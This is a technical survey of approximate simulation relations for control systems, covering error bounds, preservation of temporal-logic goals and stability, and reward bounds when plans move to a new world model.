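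Another test replaces a 21-mode system with a single-mode model. The theorem for hybrid systems in an earlier section did not allow this, because it treated outputs in different modes as infinitely far apart. Here the output contains only continuous variables. Each mode is a damped oscillation, slightly faster than the one before. As the ratio between the fastest and slowest frequencies rises from 1.1 to 1.4, both the simulated errors and the 90% bounds grow.

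The method fails for the first example, in which the noise does not shrink with the state. The gap reaches every level r with probability 1, so V₀ would have to be at least r² for every r, and no finite V exists. Zamani, Tkachev and Abate (2016), in *Towards Scalable Synthesis of Stochastic Control Systems*, instead bound an average of the distance at each time separately. In the first example, the mean squared gap never exceeds 0.0134, but this does not rule out a large gap at some point during a long run.

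### An output tolerance and a mismatch probability

*Verification of General Markov Decision Processes by Approximate Similarity Relations* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2016) uses a relation with two tolerances, an output distance ε and a mismatch probability (written p here). Related states must have outputs within ε of each other. For every input of the abstract system, the interface must supply a concrete input for which the next states are again related with probability at least 1 − p.

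This probability depends on how the two systems' random moves are paired. Two separate coin tosses agree half the time, but if one toss decides both results, the results always agree, and each is still heads half the time. The definition allows any pairing, called a coupling, that leaves each system's own probabilities unchanged.

In the first example, suppose two states are related when they are at most ε apart. In the worst case, the gap is exactly ε. It shrinks to 0.5ε, and the pair leaves the relation if w widens it by more than 0.5ε. If p is the probability of leaving in one step in this worst case, the pair stays related for N steps with probability at least (1 − p)^N, so the probability of failure is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N.

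| ε | p | Failure chance over 100 steps, at most | Over 1,000 steps, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.023 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.0062 | 46% | 99.8% |
| 0.618 | 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 0.00003 | 0.3% | 3% |

The output tolerance does not depend on the length of the run, but the mismatch probability accumulates with each step, so the engineer has to know the length of the task before choosing p. The bound is conservative because it treats the gap as being at the edge of the relation at every step. With ε = 0.618, the true chance of exceeding ε within 100 steps is about one in 100,000.

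Haesaert and colleagues also allow a mismatch of probability p when the initial states are random, which raises the exponent to N + 1 and the failure chance from 9.5% to 9.6%. They prove that if the abstract system meets a goal by a margin of at least ε with probability q, the concrete system meets it with probability at least q minus the failure chance. For p = 0.001 and 100 steps, a plan that succeeds by this margin in the abstract system 98% of the time would succeed in the concrete system at least 88.4% of the time.

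Both tolerances add along a chain of models. For example, suppose the first step cuts off the noise at ±0.309, which changes it with probability 0.002 per step and causes no other output error. Removing the remaining, bounded noise then requires ε = 0.309/(1 − 0.5) = 0.618 and adds nothing to p. The chain gives p = 0.002, twice the value in the table, because this p also includes the probability of large disturbances that would have reduced the gap.

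The paper applies the method to a building with two heated zones. The concrete model has three variables: the two room temperatures and the deviation of the outdoor temperature from its mean. The abstract model omits the outdoor temperature and the noise. At each step, the interface cancels the predicted gap between the two models, leaving only the new noise. The goal is to bring both rooms to between 20.5° and 21° and keep them there. Haesaert and colleagues choose ε = 0.16 and p = 0.073, so the plan has to keep the abstract model within a band 0.18° wide.

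With p = 0.073, the bound on the probability of failure reaches 53% after 10 steps and nearly 100% after 200. The controller therefore resets the abstract state whenever the gap exceeds ε, and then continues. This happened four times in a simulated run of 200 steps, whereas p = 0.073 allows about 15 resets on average. This p is too high because it was calculated as if the noise were equally strong in every direction. Using the published noise matrix directly gives p ≈ 0.025, which allows about five resets on average in 200 steps.

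### Learning the relation from samples

The methods above require the equations of both systems. If the engineer can only run the systems, Abate estimates the gap by comparing many random pairs of runs. For example, if 459 independent pairs never differ by more than 0.3, then with 99% confidence at least 99% of future pairs will also stay within 0.3. The number of pairs needed does not depend on how many variables the systems have. But the result covers only runs of the tested length, with the same distribution of initial states and noise. Abate describes the method only for systems without control inputs, so an engineer would have to fix the controller first and repeat the test after changing it.

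Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, aim for a guarantee that covers every controller of the abstract system. They train two neural networks on a grid of sampled state pairs. One is the interface K. The other, V, gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, and the relation consists of the pairs with outputs within ε and a score of at least 0.5. A high V therefore indicates a good match, unlike in a simulation function. Let a and b be safety margins for the score and the output gap. The networks must meet these conditions at the samples:

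1. every sampled initial state of the abstract system has a concrete initial state with which V ≥ 0.5 + a;
2. if the outputs after the next step are less than ε − b apart, V ≥ 0.5 + a, and otherwise V < 0.5 − a;
3. if V ≥ 0.5 + a, then V at the next pair is at least V + a.

Three further inequalities, the validity conditions, are meant to cover the states between the samples. They use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Let s be the grid spacing, so that every pair lies within s/2 of a sample. Let D₁ and D₂ bound how much the concrete and abstract next states can differ from those computed at the nearest sample. If L is the Lipschitz constant of V, and H₁ and H₂ are those of the output maps, the conditions are, in slightly simplified form,

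L·s/2 ≤ a,  L·max(D₁, D₂) ≤ 2a,  H₁D₁ + H₂D₂ ≤ b.

The first ensures that if the score at a sample is at least 0.5 + a, it is at least 0.5 everywhere in that sample's grid cell. The other two do the same for the score and the output gap after the next step.

In one case study, a five-variable car model tracks a three-variable one with a reported precision of 0.02, after 20 minutes of training. In the other, the first joint of a double pendulum tracks a single pendulum with a reported precision of 0.05, after 12 hours of training. The simulated outputs stay close in both cases, but the published numbers do not establish a guarantee.

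First, condition 3 is too strong. The car uses a = 0.3, so a pair with a score of 0.8 would have to lead to one with a score of at least 1.1, but no score can exceed 1. The condition is easy to repair, because the proof only needs the next score to exceed 0.5 by about 0.03 for the car and 0.11 for the pendulum.

Second, the samples are too sparse for the reported spacing. The cars have eight variables between them, and the reported spacing is 0.002. Covering all pairs of states with outputs within 0.02 would take about 4 × 10²¹ samples, but the data set has 5 × 10⁷. The pendulum example has six variables and a reported spacing of 0.015, which would take about 9 × 10⁸ samples, but the data set has 1.5 × 10⁶. Nadali and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples grows exponentially with dimension. Halving the spacing for the cars would require 2⁸ = 256 times as many samples.

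Third, the guarantee assumes that both systems never leave the region covered by the samples. Within its region, the abstract car moves forward by at least 0.054 units per step, and the region is 8 units long in that direction. The car must therefore leave the region within 149 steps, but the reported test lasts 1,000 steps.

### Learning with noise

*Stochastic Neural Simulation Relations for Control Transfer* (Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2025) combines this approach with the supermartingale bound. At every sample, V must be at least log(1 + gap) plus a margin a, where the gap is the distance between the outputs. Its average over simulated next states must be at most V − a − b, where the second margin, b, allows for the difference between this average and the true expected value. For 99% confidence, each sample needs at least M/(0.01b²) simulated noise combinations, where M bounds the variance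 of V. For a five-variable car, M is 0.1 and b is 0.02, so at least 25,000 combinations are needed, and the paper uses 40,000.

The table compares the reported guarantees with the results of 10,000 simulated runs per case. The paper uses log(1 + gap) where it should use the gap itself, so the table also gives corrected bounds.

| Transfer | Gap | Reported chance of staying within it | Corrected chance | Simulated runs that did |
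|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-variable to two-variable vehicle | 0.1 | at least 94.7% | at least 94.4% | 99.97% |
| three-variable to five-variable car | 1 | at least 92.9% | at least 89.7% | 99.5% |
| single to double pendulum | 0.1 | at least 85.7% | at least 85.0% | 91.3% |

Even the corrected figures assume that V meets its conditions, which no function can do. V would have to fall by at least a + b on average at every sample, including the one where it is smallest, and the validity conditions do not leave enough room between samples for a lower value. The supermartingale bound requires only that V not rise, but checking this at a finite set of samples requires a margin. The confidence level is also too high, because the argument gives 99% for each sample separately, while the guarantee requires all of them to be right at once. The simulated runs are therefore better evidence than the stated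 probabilities, although they last at most 2,500 steps and the bounds are supposed to hold forever.

In a fourth case, a ship model with six variables follows one with three. The paper gives no guarantee for this case because getting one would require too many samples.

### From the model to a simulator, and to the machine

In both neural papers, the "black boxes" are known equations that the training does not use. The one-step error bound described earlier, from *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, goes further and covers a physics simulator. For each state variable, it is

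learned gap + L₁√(r_x² + r_u²) + L_x r_x + L_u r_u,

where every state lies within r_x of a sampled state and every input within r_u of a sampled input. L₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the network, and L_x and L_u are those of the true error. The last three terms cover the points between samples.

The first case study is a wheeled robot that can move in any direction. Its model has two positions as states and two velocities as inputs, and each step lasts 0.3 seconds. The learned gap is at most 0.11. With r_x = 0.01, r_u = 0.014 and L₁ = 10, the other terms add about 0.197, nearly all of it from the network's Lipschitz constant. The total can therefore reach 0.307, which is more than the 0.3 that the robot can move along each axis in one step at its top speed of 1. Where the bound is that large, no interface can guarantee that the possible error from one step will be corrected in the next.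 A smoother network or a denser grid would reduce the added terms.

This guarantee also depends on the Lipschitz constants of the true error, which the method estimates from finitely many samples. If the estimates are too low, the bound may fail between samples. The estimates are especially doubtful for machines that collide with objects, because the Lipschitz constant may be very large or infinite, as it would be for the two bouncing balls.

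The robot's data come from the Gazebo simulator, and the data for a second case study, a pendulum, come from the PyBullet simulator. The bound therefore applies to the simulators, not to physical machines. To extend it to hardware, an engineer would need a separate bound on the difference between the simulator and the machine, and could add it to the first.

Measuring the hardware directly at the same density would take about four and a half years, not counting the time needed to move the robot to each starting position. A square grid that meets the robot's sampling requirement has nearly 5 × 10⁸ combinations of states and inputs, and each measurement takes 0.3 seconds.

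## Which pass-or-fail goals survive a bounded output error

For a safety goal, an engineer can allow for an output gap of ε by enlarging the unsafe set. Many pass-or-fail goals have several stages, such as visiting some places in order and avoiding others on the way. For these, a similar adjustment ensures that a plan that succeeds in the abstract system also succeeds in the concrete one.

### Writing goals as formulas

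Temporal logic builds specifications from regions of the output space. The simplest formulas are "in S" and "outside S", where S is a region. Fainekos and colleagues combine them using "and", "or", "not" and four temporal operators:

- "always φ" holds if φ holds at every moment from now on;
- "eventually φ" holds if φ holds now or at some later moment;
- "φ until ψ" holds if ψ holds at some moment and φ holds at every moment before it;
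- "φ releases ψ" holds if ψ holds up to and including the first moment at which φ holds, or forever if φ never does.

Operators can be nested. For example, "eventually (in A and eventually in B)" requires the system to visit A and then B, and "always eventually in A" requires it to keep returning to A.

### Tightening a formula

The engineer first moves every "not" inward until it applies only to single regions, using these rules:

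| Formula | Equivalent formula |
|---|---|
| not (φ and ψ) | (not φ) or (not ψ) |
| not (φ or ψ) | (not φ) and (not ψ) |
| not always φ | eventually not φ |
| not eventually φ | always not φ |
| not (φ until ψ) | (not φ) releases (not ψ) |
| not (φ releases ψ) | (not φ) until (not ψ) |

"Not in S" then becomes "outside S". This step shows which regions the system has to enter and which it has to avoid. The engineer then shrinks each region to be entered to

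C(S, ε) = { y : every output within ε of y lies in S }

and enlarges each region to be avoided to N(S, ε), the set of all outputs within ε of S. Both changes make the goal harder. Shrinking a region that the system has to avoid would make the goal easier, which is why the "not"s have to move first.

Write φ_ε for the tightened version of φ. Let z be a trajectory of the abstract system and x a trajectory of the concrete system, with outputs at most ε apart at every moment. If z satisfies φ_ε, then x satisfies φ. The proof is by induction, starting with single regions and working up to larger formulas:

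1. If φ is "in S", the output of z lies in C(S, ε). The output of x is within ε of it and therefore lies in S. If φ is "outside S", the output of z is more than ε from every point of S, so the output of x lies outside S.
2. If φ is "φ₁ and φ₂", z satisfies both tightened parts, so x satisfies both original parts by the induction hypothesis. For "or", the same argument applies to one of the parts.
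3. If φ is "φ₁ until φ₂", there is a moment t at which z satisfies the tightened φ₂, and z satisfies the tightened φ₁ at every earlier moment. From any moment on, the rest of x stays within ε of the rest of z, so the induction hypothesis applies there too. So x satisfies φ₂ at t and φ₁ at every earlier moment. The other temporal operators work the same way.

The induction would fail if "not" appeared in front of a larger formula, because x may satisfy φ even if z does not satisfy φ_ε.

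In control, one plan that satisfies φ_ε is enough, but in verification every trajectory of the abstract system has to satisfy it.

### A robot with four areas to visit

Fainekos and colleagues apply this to the robot that tracks a moving point. Its workspace is about 100 units long and 60 wide and contains four areas. The robot starts at rest in area 1. It must visit areas 2, 3 and 4 in that order, then return to area 1 and stay there, avoiding areas 2 and 3 on the way back. As a formula, the task is

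always in the workspace, and eventually (in 2, and eventually (in 3, and eventually (in 4, and ((outside 2 and outside 3) until always in 1)))).

The robot has to enter area 2 early in the task and avoid it later. The tightened formula therefore uses a smaller area 2 for the visit and a larger one for the avoidance. In the ring between the two boundaries, the point counts as neither inside nor outside area 2, because the robot could be on either side of the true boundary.

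The point's top speed is 0.5, so ε is 1. Fainekos and colleagues shrink and enlarge the regions by slightly more than 1, because their version of the proof requires the gap to be strictly smaller than the adjustment. They also keep the corners of the enlarged areas sharp instead of rounding them, which tightens the goal slightly more than necessary but keeps all the regions polygons.

The tightened workspace is divided into 40 cells so that all positions in a cell have the same status with respect to every region. A program turns the formula into an automaton with 5 states, which tracks how much of the task is complete. Combining the cells and an artificial starting state with the automaton gives 41 × 5 = 205 states to search. The shortest route makes 22 moves between cells and ends in a cell of area 1, where the point stays. In each cell along the way, a simple velocity rule drives the point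 to the edge shared with the next cell.

In the simulation, the robot's path is almost identical to the point's, which Fainekos and colleagues attribute to the low speed. In a second task, the robot alternates between two areas forever while avoiding an obstacle. The point's top speed in this task is 3, so ε is 6, and tightening the goal would have removed any area less than 12 units wide.

### The price of tightening

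With ε = 0.4, a target disc of radius 1 shrinks to radius 0.6 and keeps 36% of its area. A corridor 0.7 wide closes, because the enlarged walls take 0.4 from each side.

A robot may still be able to use that corridor. The tracking robot's ε is twice the point's top speed, so ε = 0.4 corresponds to a speed of 0.2. If the planner lowers the speed to 0.1, ε falls to 0.2, leaving a strip 0.3 wide along the middle of the corridor. At a speed of 0.2, the planner finds no plan even though the original goal is possible. Any method that relies on a tightened goal can produce such a false negative.

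The wording of the formula can also cause false negatives. Suppose a robot must always be in room A or room B, and the rooms share a wide doorway. Shrinking each room separately by 0.4 leaves a gap 0.8 wide between them, which the point can't cross without violating the tightened goal. Merging the rooms into one region before shrinking removes the gap. Formulas with the same meaning can therefore become different goals when tightened, so merging regions first is worthwhile.

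### What a two-way relation adds

Approximate bisimulation limits the false negatives. *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (Girard, 2010) studies the goals of staying in a safe set S and of reaching a target as quickly as possible without leaving S.

For the first goal, a program computes the most permissive controller that keeps the model in C(S, ε). This controller allows every input that does not make failure possible. The engineer then builds a second controller, for the concrete system, which allows in each state any input that the model's controller allows in some related model state. Girard proves that this second controller keeps the concrete system in S. It needs no memory, unlike some of the controllers in the section on finite models.

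Failure on the model is informative too, because the relation works in both directions, as the section on finite models explained. Applying that argument to the shrunken and enlarged sets gives the last two rows of this table:

| Result for the model | Conclusion for the concrete system, from related states |
|---|---|
| it can stay in C(S, ε) | it can stay in S |
| it cannot stay in C(S, ε) | it cannot stay in C(S, 2ε) |
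| it cannot stay in N(S, ε) | it cannot stay in S |

If the model can stay in N(S, ε) but not in C(S, ε), the original goal remains undecided. The second conclusion is useful only if ε is small compared with the size of S. For the corridor, it would mean that the robot cannot stay 0.8 away from both walls, which is already obvious because the corridor is only 0.7 wide.

Girard tests this on the boost converter, the voltage-raising circuit from the section on finite models. The current must stay between 1.1 and 1.6 and the rescaled voltage between 5.4 and 5.9. With ε = 0.05, the model has 169,744 states in the shrunken rectangle and 383,161 in the enlarged one. The program finds the most permissive controller for the shrunken rectangle after 2 rounds and for the enlarged one after 4. The most permissive controller for the concrete system allows every input that the controller for the shrunken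 rectangle allows and no input that the controller for the enlarged one forbids.

For the second goal, the program computes how many steps the model needs to reach the target. In each concrete state, the controller uses the input of the related model state with the fewest steps left. It needs at least the true minimum number of steps, and at most the minimum for a goal whose safe set and target are both smaller by 2ε. The enlarged sets give a lower bound on the true minimum. In the converter example, ε is 0.1 and the target is a square with sides of 0.5, so the target also keeps only 36% of its area.

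Both pairs of bounds converge to the true answer as ε decreases, provided that small changes to the goal only slightly change what is achievable. Girard points out that bounds from an earlier method using only one-way relations may never meet. Even with a two-way relation, some goals remain undecided. Suppose a system's output is always 1 and the goal is to stay at or below 1. The system meets the goal, but for every ε > 0, a model that also stays at 1 fails the shrunken goal and meets the enlarged one.

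### The margin of a trajectory

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, measure how much error a successful trajectory can tolerate. Their "robustness degree", or margin, is the distance from a trajectory to the nearest one with the opposite result, taken as positive if the trajectory meets the goal and negative if it fails. As before, the distance between two trajectories is the largest gap between them at any moment.

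If a plan meets the goal with a margin above ε, every trajectory within ε of it also meets the goal. If the margin is below −ε, all those trajectories fail. A margin of exactly ε is not enough, because a trajectory exactly ε away may fail.

For example, suppose a signal has two samples, and the goal is to stay in [1, 2] until it enters [0, 1). Fainekos and Pappas calculate that the signal 1, 0.5 meets this goal with a margin of 0.5, because the second sample would have to change by 0.5 to leave [0, 1). The signal 1.7, 1.3 fails, with a margin of −0.3.

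Computing the margin exactly requires the set of all trajectories that meet the goal, which usually has no workable description. Fainekos and Pappas therefore compute an estimate directly from the formula:

| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| in S | distance to the boundary of S, negative if outside S |
| not φ | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller value |
| φ or ψ | the larger value |
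| always φ | the lowest value of φ from now on |
| eventually φ | the highest value of φ from now on |
| φ until ψ | at each moment, the smaller of ψ's value and the lowest earlier value of φ; then the highest of these |

(In continuous time, "lowest" and "highest" mean the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound.)

Suppose a plan passes 0.3 from the centre of a target disc of radius 1 and never comes closer than 0.5 to a wall. "Eventually in the target" has the value 0.7 and "always outside the walls" has the value 0.5, so the estimate for both together is the smaller value, 0.5. If the robot stays within ε = 0.4 of the plan, it will reach the target without hitting a wall, because 0.4 is less than 0.5.

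The estimate never exceeds the true margin in magnitude, so it is safe to use. If the estimate is above ε, the plan satisfies the tightened formula. Conversely, if the plan satisfies that formula, the estimate is at least ε. Tightening is convenient before planning, and the estimate can be used to check a finished plan.

However, the estimate has the same weakness as shrinking the rooms separately. For the signal 1, 0.5, the estimate is 0, although the margin is 0.5. The first sample lies on the boundary between two regions, so its value is 0 for each region, but the signal would still meet the goal if that sample moved slightly to either side. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the estimate equals the margin when a trajectory meets a goal that contains only "and", "always" and conditions on single regions.

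The margin can also cover motion between samples, which matters for models that match the concrete system only at sampling instants. Suppose samples are one time unit apart, the concrete output is within 0.4 of the model's at each sample, and it moves at most 0.2 per time unit. The concrete output is then always within 0.1 of its value at the nearest sample. If the model meets an "always" goal at the samples with a margin above 0.5, the concrete system meets it at every moment. For goals with time limits, Fainekos and Pappas also require the samples to be close enough together.

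### One margin for many trajectories

Verification has to cover a whole set of trajectories, whereas a plan has only one to check. In *MTL Robust Testing and Verification for LPV Systems*, Fainekos and Pappas use margins to check the whole set with a finite number of simulations. Their first example is an electrical circuit with ten state variables, whose capacitances are uncertain by about 0.5% and may vary over time. No voltage may exceed 2 in magnitude, and the output voltage must settle between 0.8 and 1.2 within 3 time units.

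One method approximates the circuit by one with fixed capacitances and computes a bisimulation function between the two, which bounds the difference between their outputs by ε. It then tightens the goal by ε and simulates the fixed circuit. If a simulation meets the tightened goal with margin to spare, all initial states within some neighbourhood of its starting point also meet the goal. The method adds simulations until these neighbourhoods cover the whole initial set.

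| Initial voltages between | ε | Simulations needed |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.01 | 0.1124 | 1 |
| ±0.03 | 0.1150 | 1 |
| ±0.06 | 0.1198 | 33 |
| ±0.1 | 0.1281 | 1,057 |

The circuit meets the goal in all four cases. In the last case, the tightened goal requires the output voltage to settle between about 0.93 and 1.07, a band about a third as wide as the original. The number of simulations grows quickly from row to row, even though ε rises only slightly, because the initial set grows and its less favourable states leave smaller margins.

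Their second example is nonlinear because of a sin²(x₂) term. Since sin² lies between 0 and 1, they replace it with an unknown parameter in that range, which makes the system linear with ε = 0.2125. Both variables have to stay within ±0.4 from time 8 onwards, and subtracting ε tightens this limit to ±0.1875. Thirteen simulations are enough to prove that the nonlinear system meets the original goal.

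### Goals with no margin

A goal that requires an exact value does not survive any positive error bound ε. For example, the target of "the output is eventually exactly 3" is a single point, and shrinking it by any positive ε leaves the empty set. A goal that counts crossings does not survive either, because an arbitrarily small perturbation can make a continuous output that crosses a line exactly once cross it three times.

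Convergence has the same problem. Fainekos and Pappas note that e^(−t) approaches 0 but never reaches it, so it does not satisfy "eventually at or below 0", and conclude that their logic cannot express convergence. A richer logic could express it, but a relation with positive ε still would not preserve it. For example, suppose the real system is ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin t and the model is ẋ₂ = −x₂, with the same initial state. The simulation function for the stable system in an earlier section gives ε = 0.1. The model converges to 0, while the real system keeps oscillating with an amplitude of about 0.07. A weaker goal does survive, namely that for any c > 0 the real system eventually stays within 0.1 + c of 0.

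### Goals about variables outside the output

An approximate simulation relation bounds only the difference between outputs. Suppose a robot carries vaccines, and the output is its position. Even if a model matches this position exactly, the vaccines may become too warm on a route that satisfies every goal about position. Reducing the error bound ε does not help, because the relation does not compare temperatures.

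Staying within 0.4 of the moving point does not by itself limit the tracking robot's speed, even though speed is closely related to position. A robot that oscillated around a stationary point with an amplitude of 0.1, about 16 times per time unit, would reach a speed of about 10 and still satisfy the bound.

The simulation function bounds the tracking robot's speed as well as its output error. With α = 100, the function V contains the term 100‖x − z + 2ẋ‖², which depends on the robot's velocity ẋ. If the point's top speed is 0.2 and V never exceeds 0.4, the robot's speed never exceeds about 0.201. The output error bound ε alone does not give this speed limit.

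If V does not bound the variable of interest, the engineer has to add that variable to the output and compute a new ε, which may be much larger. Suppose the variable is velocity. If the point reverses direction at its top speed of 0.2, its velocity jumps by 0.4, but the robot's velocity cannot jump. The two velocities therefore differ by at least 0.2 just before or just after the reversal, so a speed limit would have to be tightened by at least the point's top speed.

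### Stability

An equilibrium is a state at which a system can remain at rest. It is stable if we can keep trajectories as close to it as we like by starting them close enough. Stability therefore depends on distances between states. A bisimulation does not limit these distances, so even an exact bisimulation need not preserve stability.

An exact bisimulation can relate a stable system to an unstable one. Suppose the stable system ẋ = −x has output x, and the unstable system ẏ = y has output 1/y, or 0 if y = 0. The relation pairs x = 0 with y = 0, and every other x with y = 1/x, so paired states have equal outputs. After time t, the states are e^(−t)x and e^t y, which are still paired, so each system can match every move of the other. The relation pairs nonzero states close to 0 in one system with states far from 0 in the other.

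*Pre-orders for Reasoning about Stability* (Prabhakar, Dullerud and Viswanathan, 2012) cites earlier work that showed this failure for equilibria and added continuity conditions to the relation. Such conditions exclude the pairing above because 1/x is not continuous at 0.

Continuity is not enough to preserve the stability of a reference trajectory, which requires nearby trajectories to stay close to it. *Stability Preserving Simulations and Bisimulations for Hybrid Systems* (Prabhakar, Dullerud and Viswanathan, 2015) proves that bisimulations meeting the earlier continuity conditions can fail to preserve it. For example, the map y = ln x pairs the system ẋ = x, restricted to positive x, with the system ẏ = 1. If the outputs are ln x and y, this pairing is again an exact bisimulation and is continuous in both directions, but trajectories of the second system stay a constant distance apart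 while those of the first diverge.

| | Second system (y) | First system (x = e^y) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | 0 and 0.00995 | 1 and 1.01 |
| Gap at the start | 0.00995 | 0.01 |
| Gap after 5 time units | 0.00995 | 1.48 |

Two trajectories of the second system stay the same distance apart, so each is stable. In the first system, the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of e^t, because converting y back to x multiplies a small gap by about e^y, and y keeps growing.

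Prabhakar and colleagues repair the relation by requiring uniform continuity. A map is uniformly continuous if, for every target distance, there is a single starting distance such that any two states closer than the starting distance have images closer than the target distance. The map from y to e^y is not uniformly continuous.

If the relation is uniformly continuous in both directions and the abstract system is stable, then the concrete system is stable too. In outline, two concrete trajectories that start close together are matched by abstract trajectories that also start close together. The abstract trajectories stay close because the abstract system is stable, and uniform continuity then keeps the concrete trajectories close at all later times. Prabhakar and colleagues show that many classical stability proofs have this form, using a simple and obviously stable system that simulates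 the original.

These conditions repair exact relations, but an approximate relation can hold even if the model is stable and the concrete system is unstable on a scale smaller than ε. Let the concrete system be ẋ₁ = x₁ − 100x₁³ and the model ẋ₂ = −x₂, with both starting at the same state between −0.1 and 0.1. The outputs x₁ and x₂ stay within 0.1 of each other, so the two systems are approximately bisimilar with ε = 0.1. The model's equilibrium at 0 is stable, but the concrete system's is unstable because x₁ rises toward 0.1 from any state between 0 and 0.1.

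Systems with inputs require further conditions. *Pre-orders for reasoning about stability properties with respect to input* (Prabhakar, Liu and Murray, 2013) defines a relation between hybrid systems that preserves incremental stability, the property needed for the approximately bisimilar symbolic models in an earlier section.

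## Numerical goals and goals moved to a new world model

Many goals give each outcome a numerical score instead of classing it as a success or a failure. A heating controller may lose a point for every degree of error, and a delivery robot may score higher the sooner it arrives. For such goals, the engineer needs to know how far the actual score can fall below the predicted score when the outputs differ from the predicted outputs by up to ε.

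### From output error to value error

Suppose that a system earns a reward r(y) at every step, where y is its output at that step. Later rewards count for less, so the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The value of an output trajectory y₀, y₁, y₂, … is

V = r(y₀) + γr(y₁) + γ²r(y₂) + …

Suppose also that the reward changes by at most L per unit of output distance. For example, if the reward is minus the distance to a charging station, L is 1.

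A bound on the value follows from a short derivation. An approximate simulation relation pairs trajectories whose outputs are within ε of each other at every step. Their rewards therefore differ by at most Lε at every step, and their values by at most

B = Lε + γLε + γ²Lε + … = Lε/(1 − γ).

With L = 1, ε = 0.4 and γ = 0.95, B = 0.4/0.05 = 8. The weights γᵗ sum to 20, so an error of 8 in the value means an error of 0.4 in the average reward per step.

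The derivation makes four assumptions:

- The reward depends only on the output. It does not cover the cost of the inputs, and an interface may use far more energy than the plan predicts.
- Both models use the same reward function and the same discount factor.
- Matching moves take the same time, so the two rewards at step t have the same weight.
- No disturbance can change the outcome of an input. Otherwise the relation has to be an alternating one, as in the section on finite models.

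### What each direction guarantees

A world model is the transition system that an agent uses to predict the outcomes of its actions. Suppose an agent makes a plan with an old world model and then obtains a more accurate one. If the new model can follow the old one with precision ε, the plan's value in the new model is at least its predicted value minus B.

The plan may still be far from the best one available, even though the guarantee holds. The tracking robot can follow the moving point, whose top speed is 0.2, to within 0.4. A plan that takes the point to a charging station 100 units away needs 500 time units. But the robot has no speed limit. With an acceleration of 0.219, it could speed up for half the distance, brake for the other half and arrive after about 43 time units, less than a tenth of the time.

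To rule this out, the old model must also be able to follow the new one. Write V*_old and V*_new for the best values that the two models allow. The best trajectory of the new model then has a partner in the old model that is worth at most B less, so V*_old ≥ V*_new − B. If the agent carries over the best plan of the old model, it earns at least

V*_old − B ≥ V*_new − 2B.

The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors and then receives the reward behind its chosen door at every step. The old model predicts a reward of 0.6 behind both doors, but in the new model the rewards are 1 behind the left door and 0.2 behind the right one. If the output is the reward itself, each model approximately simulates the other with ε = 0.4. The agent may choose the right door, since the old model predicts the same reward behind both. With γ = 0.95, it expects a value of 12 but gets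 4, which is B less. The left door would have given it 20, which is 2B more than it gets.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), on world models for machine-learning agents, proves that an agent picks the best option if that option's true value exceeds every other option's by more than twice the largest prediction error. The left door leads by 16, exactly twice the error of 8, so it doesn't meet this condition.

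### Rewards with a threshold

A discontinuous reward function has no finite Lipschitz constant L. For example, suppose the reward is 1 if the output is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. If the old model's output stays at 10 forever and the new model's output stays at 10 − ε, their values are 20 and 0, however small ε > 0 is.

Replacing the jump with a steep slope does not help much. If the reward rises from 0 to 1 as the output goes from 9.9 to 10, L is 10 and B is 80 for ε = 0.4. This bound is useless because no two values can differ by more than 20. If the reward rises between 9 and 10 instead, B is 8 again.

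If the reward is discontinuous, we can adjust it in the same way as the regions in the previous section. Let r⁻(y) be the lowest reward at any output within ε of y, and r⁺(y) the highest. If the new model can follow the old one, the plan's value in the new model is at least its value in the old model under r⁻. If the old model can follow the new one, no plan in the new model has a value greater than V*_old computed under r⁺.

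In the example, r⁻ is 1 only for outputs of at least 10.4. A plan to stay at 10 therefore has value 0 under r⁻, while a plan to stay at 10.4 has the full value of 20 in both models. If the reward has a finite L, r⁻ is at most Lε below r, which gives the bound B again.

### Reaching a target as soon as possible

A small change in a system's trajectory can also greatly change the time it takes to reach a target, because a trajectory that just misses the target may need much longer to come back. Mazo and Tabuada (2010), in *Symbolic Approximate Time-Optimal Control*, use a symbolic model to bound this time from above and below.

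For the upper bound, they shrink the target and compute how soon a controller can bring the model into it if an opponent chooses among the possible successors. This requires the concrete system to follow the model in the alternating sense. For the lower bound, they enlarge the target and let the controller choose the successors too. This requires the concrete system to be deterministic and the model to follow it in the ordinary sense.

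Their first example is a point on a line whose acceleration the controller sets once per second. The target is any state with position and velocity both between −1 and 1, and ε is 0.15. The table gives times in seconds. The fourth column is for a continuous-time controller designed to reach the origin itself as fast as possible.

| Initial position and velocity | Lower bound | Symbolic controller | Controller for the origin | Upper bound |
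|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 and 6 | 9 | 14 | 12.66 | 29 |
| 3 and 0 | 2 | 3 | 2.53 | 7 |

If the acceleration lies between −1 and 1, the shortest possible time from the first state to the target is about 11.8 seconds. The symbolic controller takes close to that time, although its guaranteed upper bound is 29 seconds. Mazo and Tabuada explain that the bound assumes the worst successor at every step, whereas the running controller measures the state every second and so detects which successor occurred.

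This is the earlier method whose bounds may never meet, as Girard pointed out. His own bounds can converge, but the models he builds for them require incremental stability. Reissig and Rungger (2017) do not require it in *Symbolic Optimal Control*. They consider general costs that add up until the controller decides to stop, and use infinite costs to express hard constraints. They prove that their upper bounds converge to the best achievable worst-case cost as the grid becomes finer, even if that cost changes discontinuously with the state. Their controllers also need only rounded measurements. But at any given grid spacing, the engineer cannot tell from an upper bound alone how much better another controller could do.

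### Errors measured one step at a time

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, also has a result about inaccurate models, called the simulation lemma. It concerns Markov decision processes, in which each state and action determine a reward and the probabilities of the next states. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in 2002. They compare two processes with the same states and require every reward and every transition probability to differ by at most α. To keep the values of every policy within v of each other, α has to be of the order of

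(v/(NTG))²,

where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps that matter after discounting, and G is the largest total reward over T steps. Doubling T therefore makes the requirement at least four times as strict.

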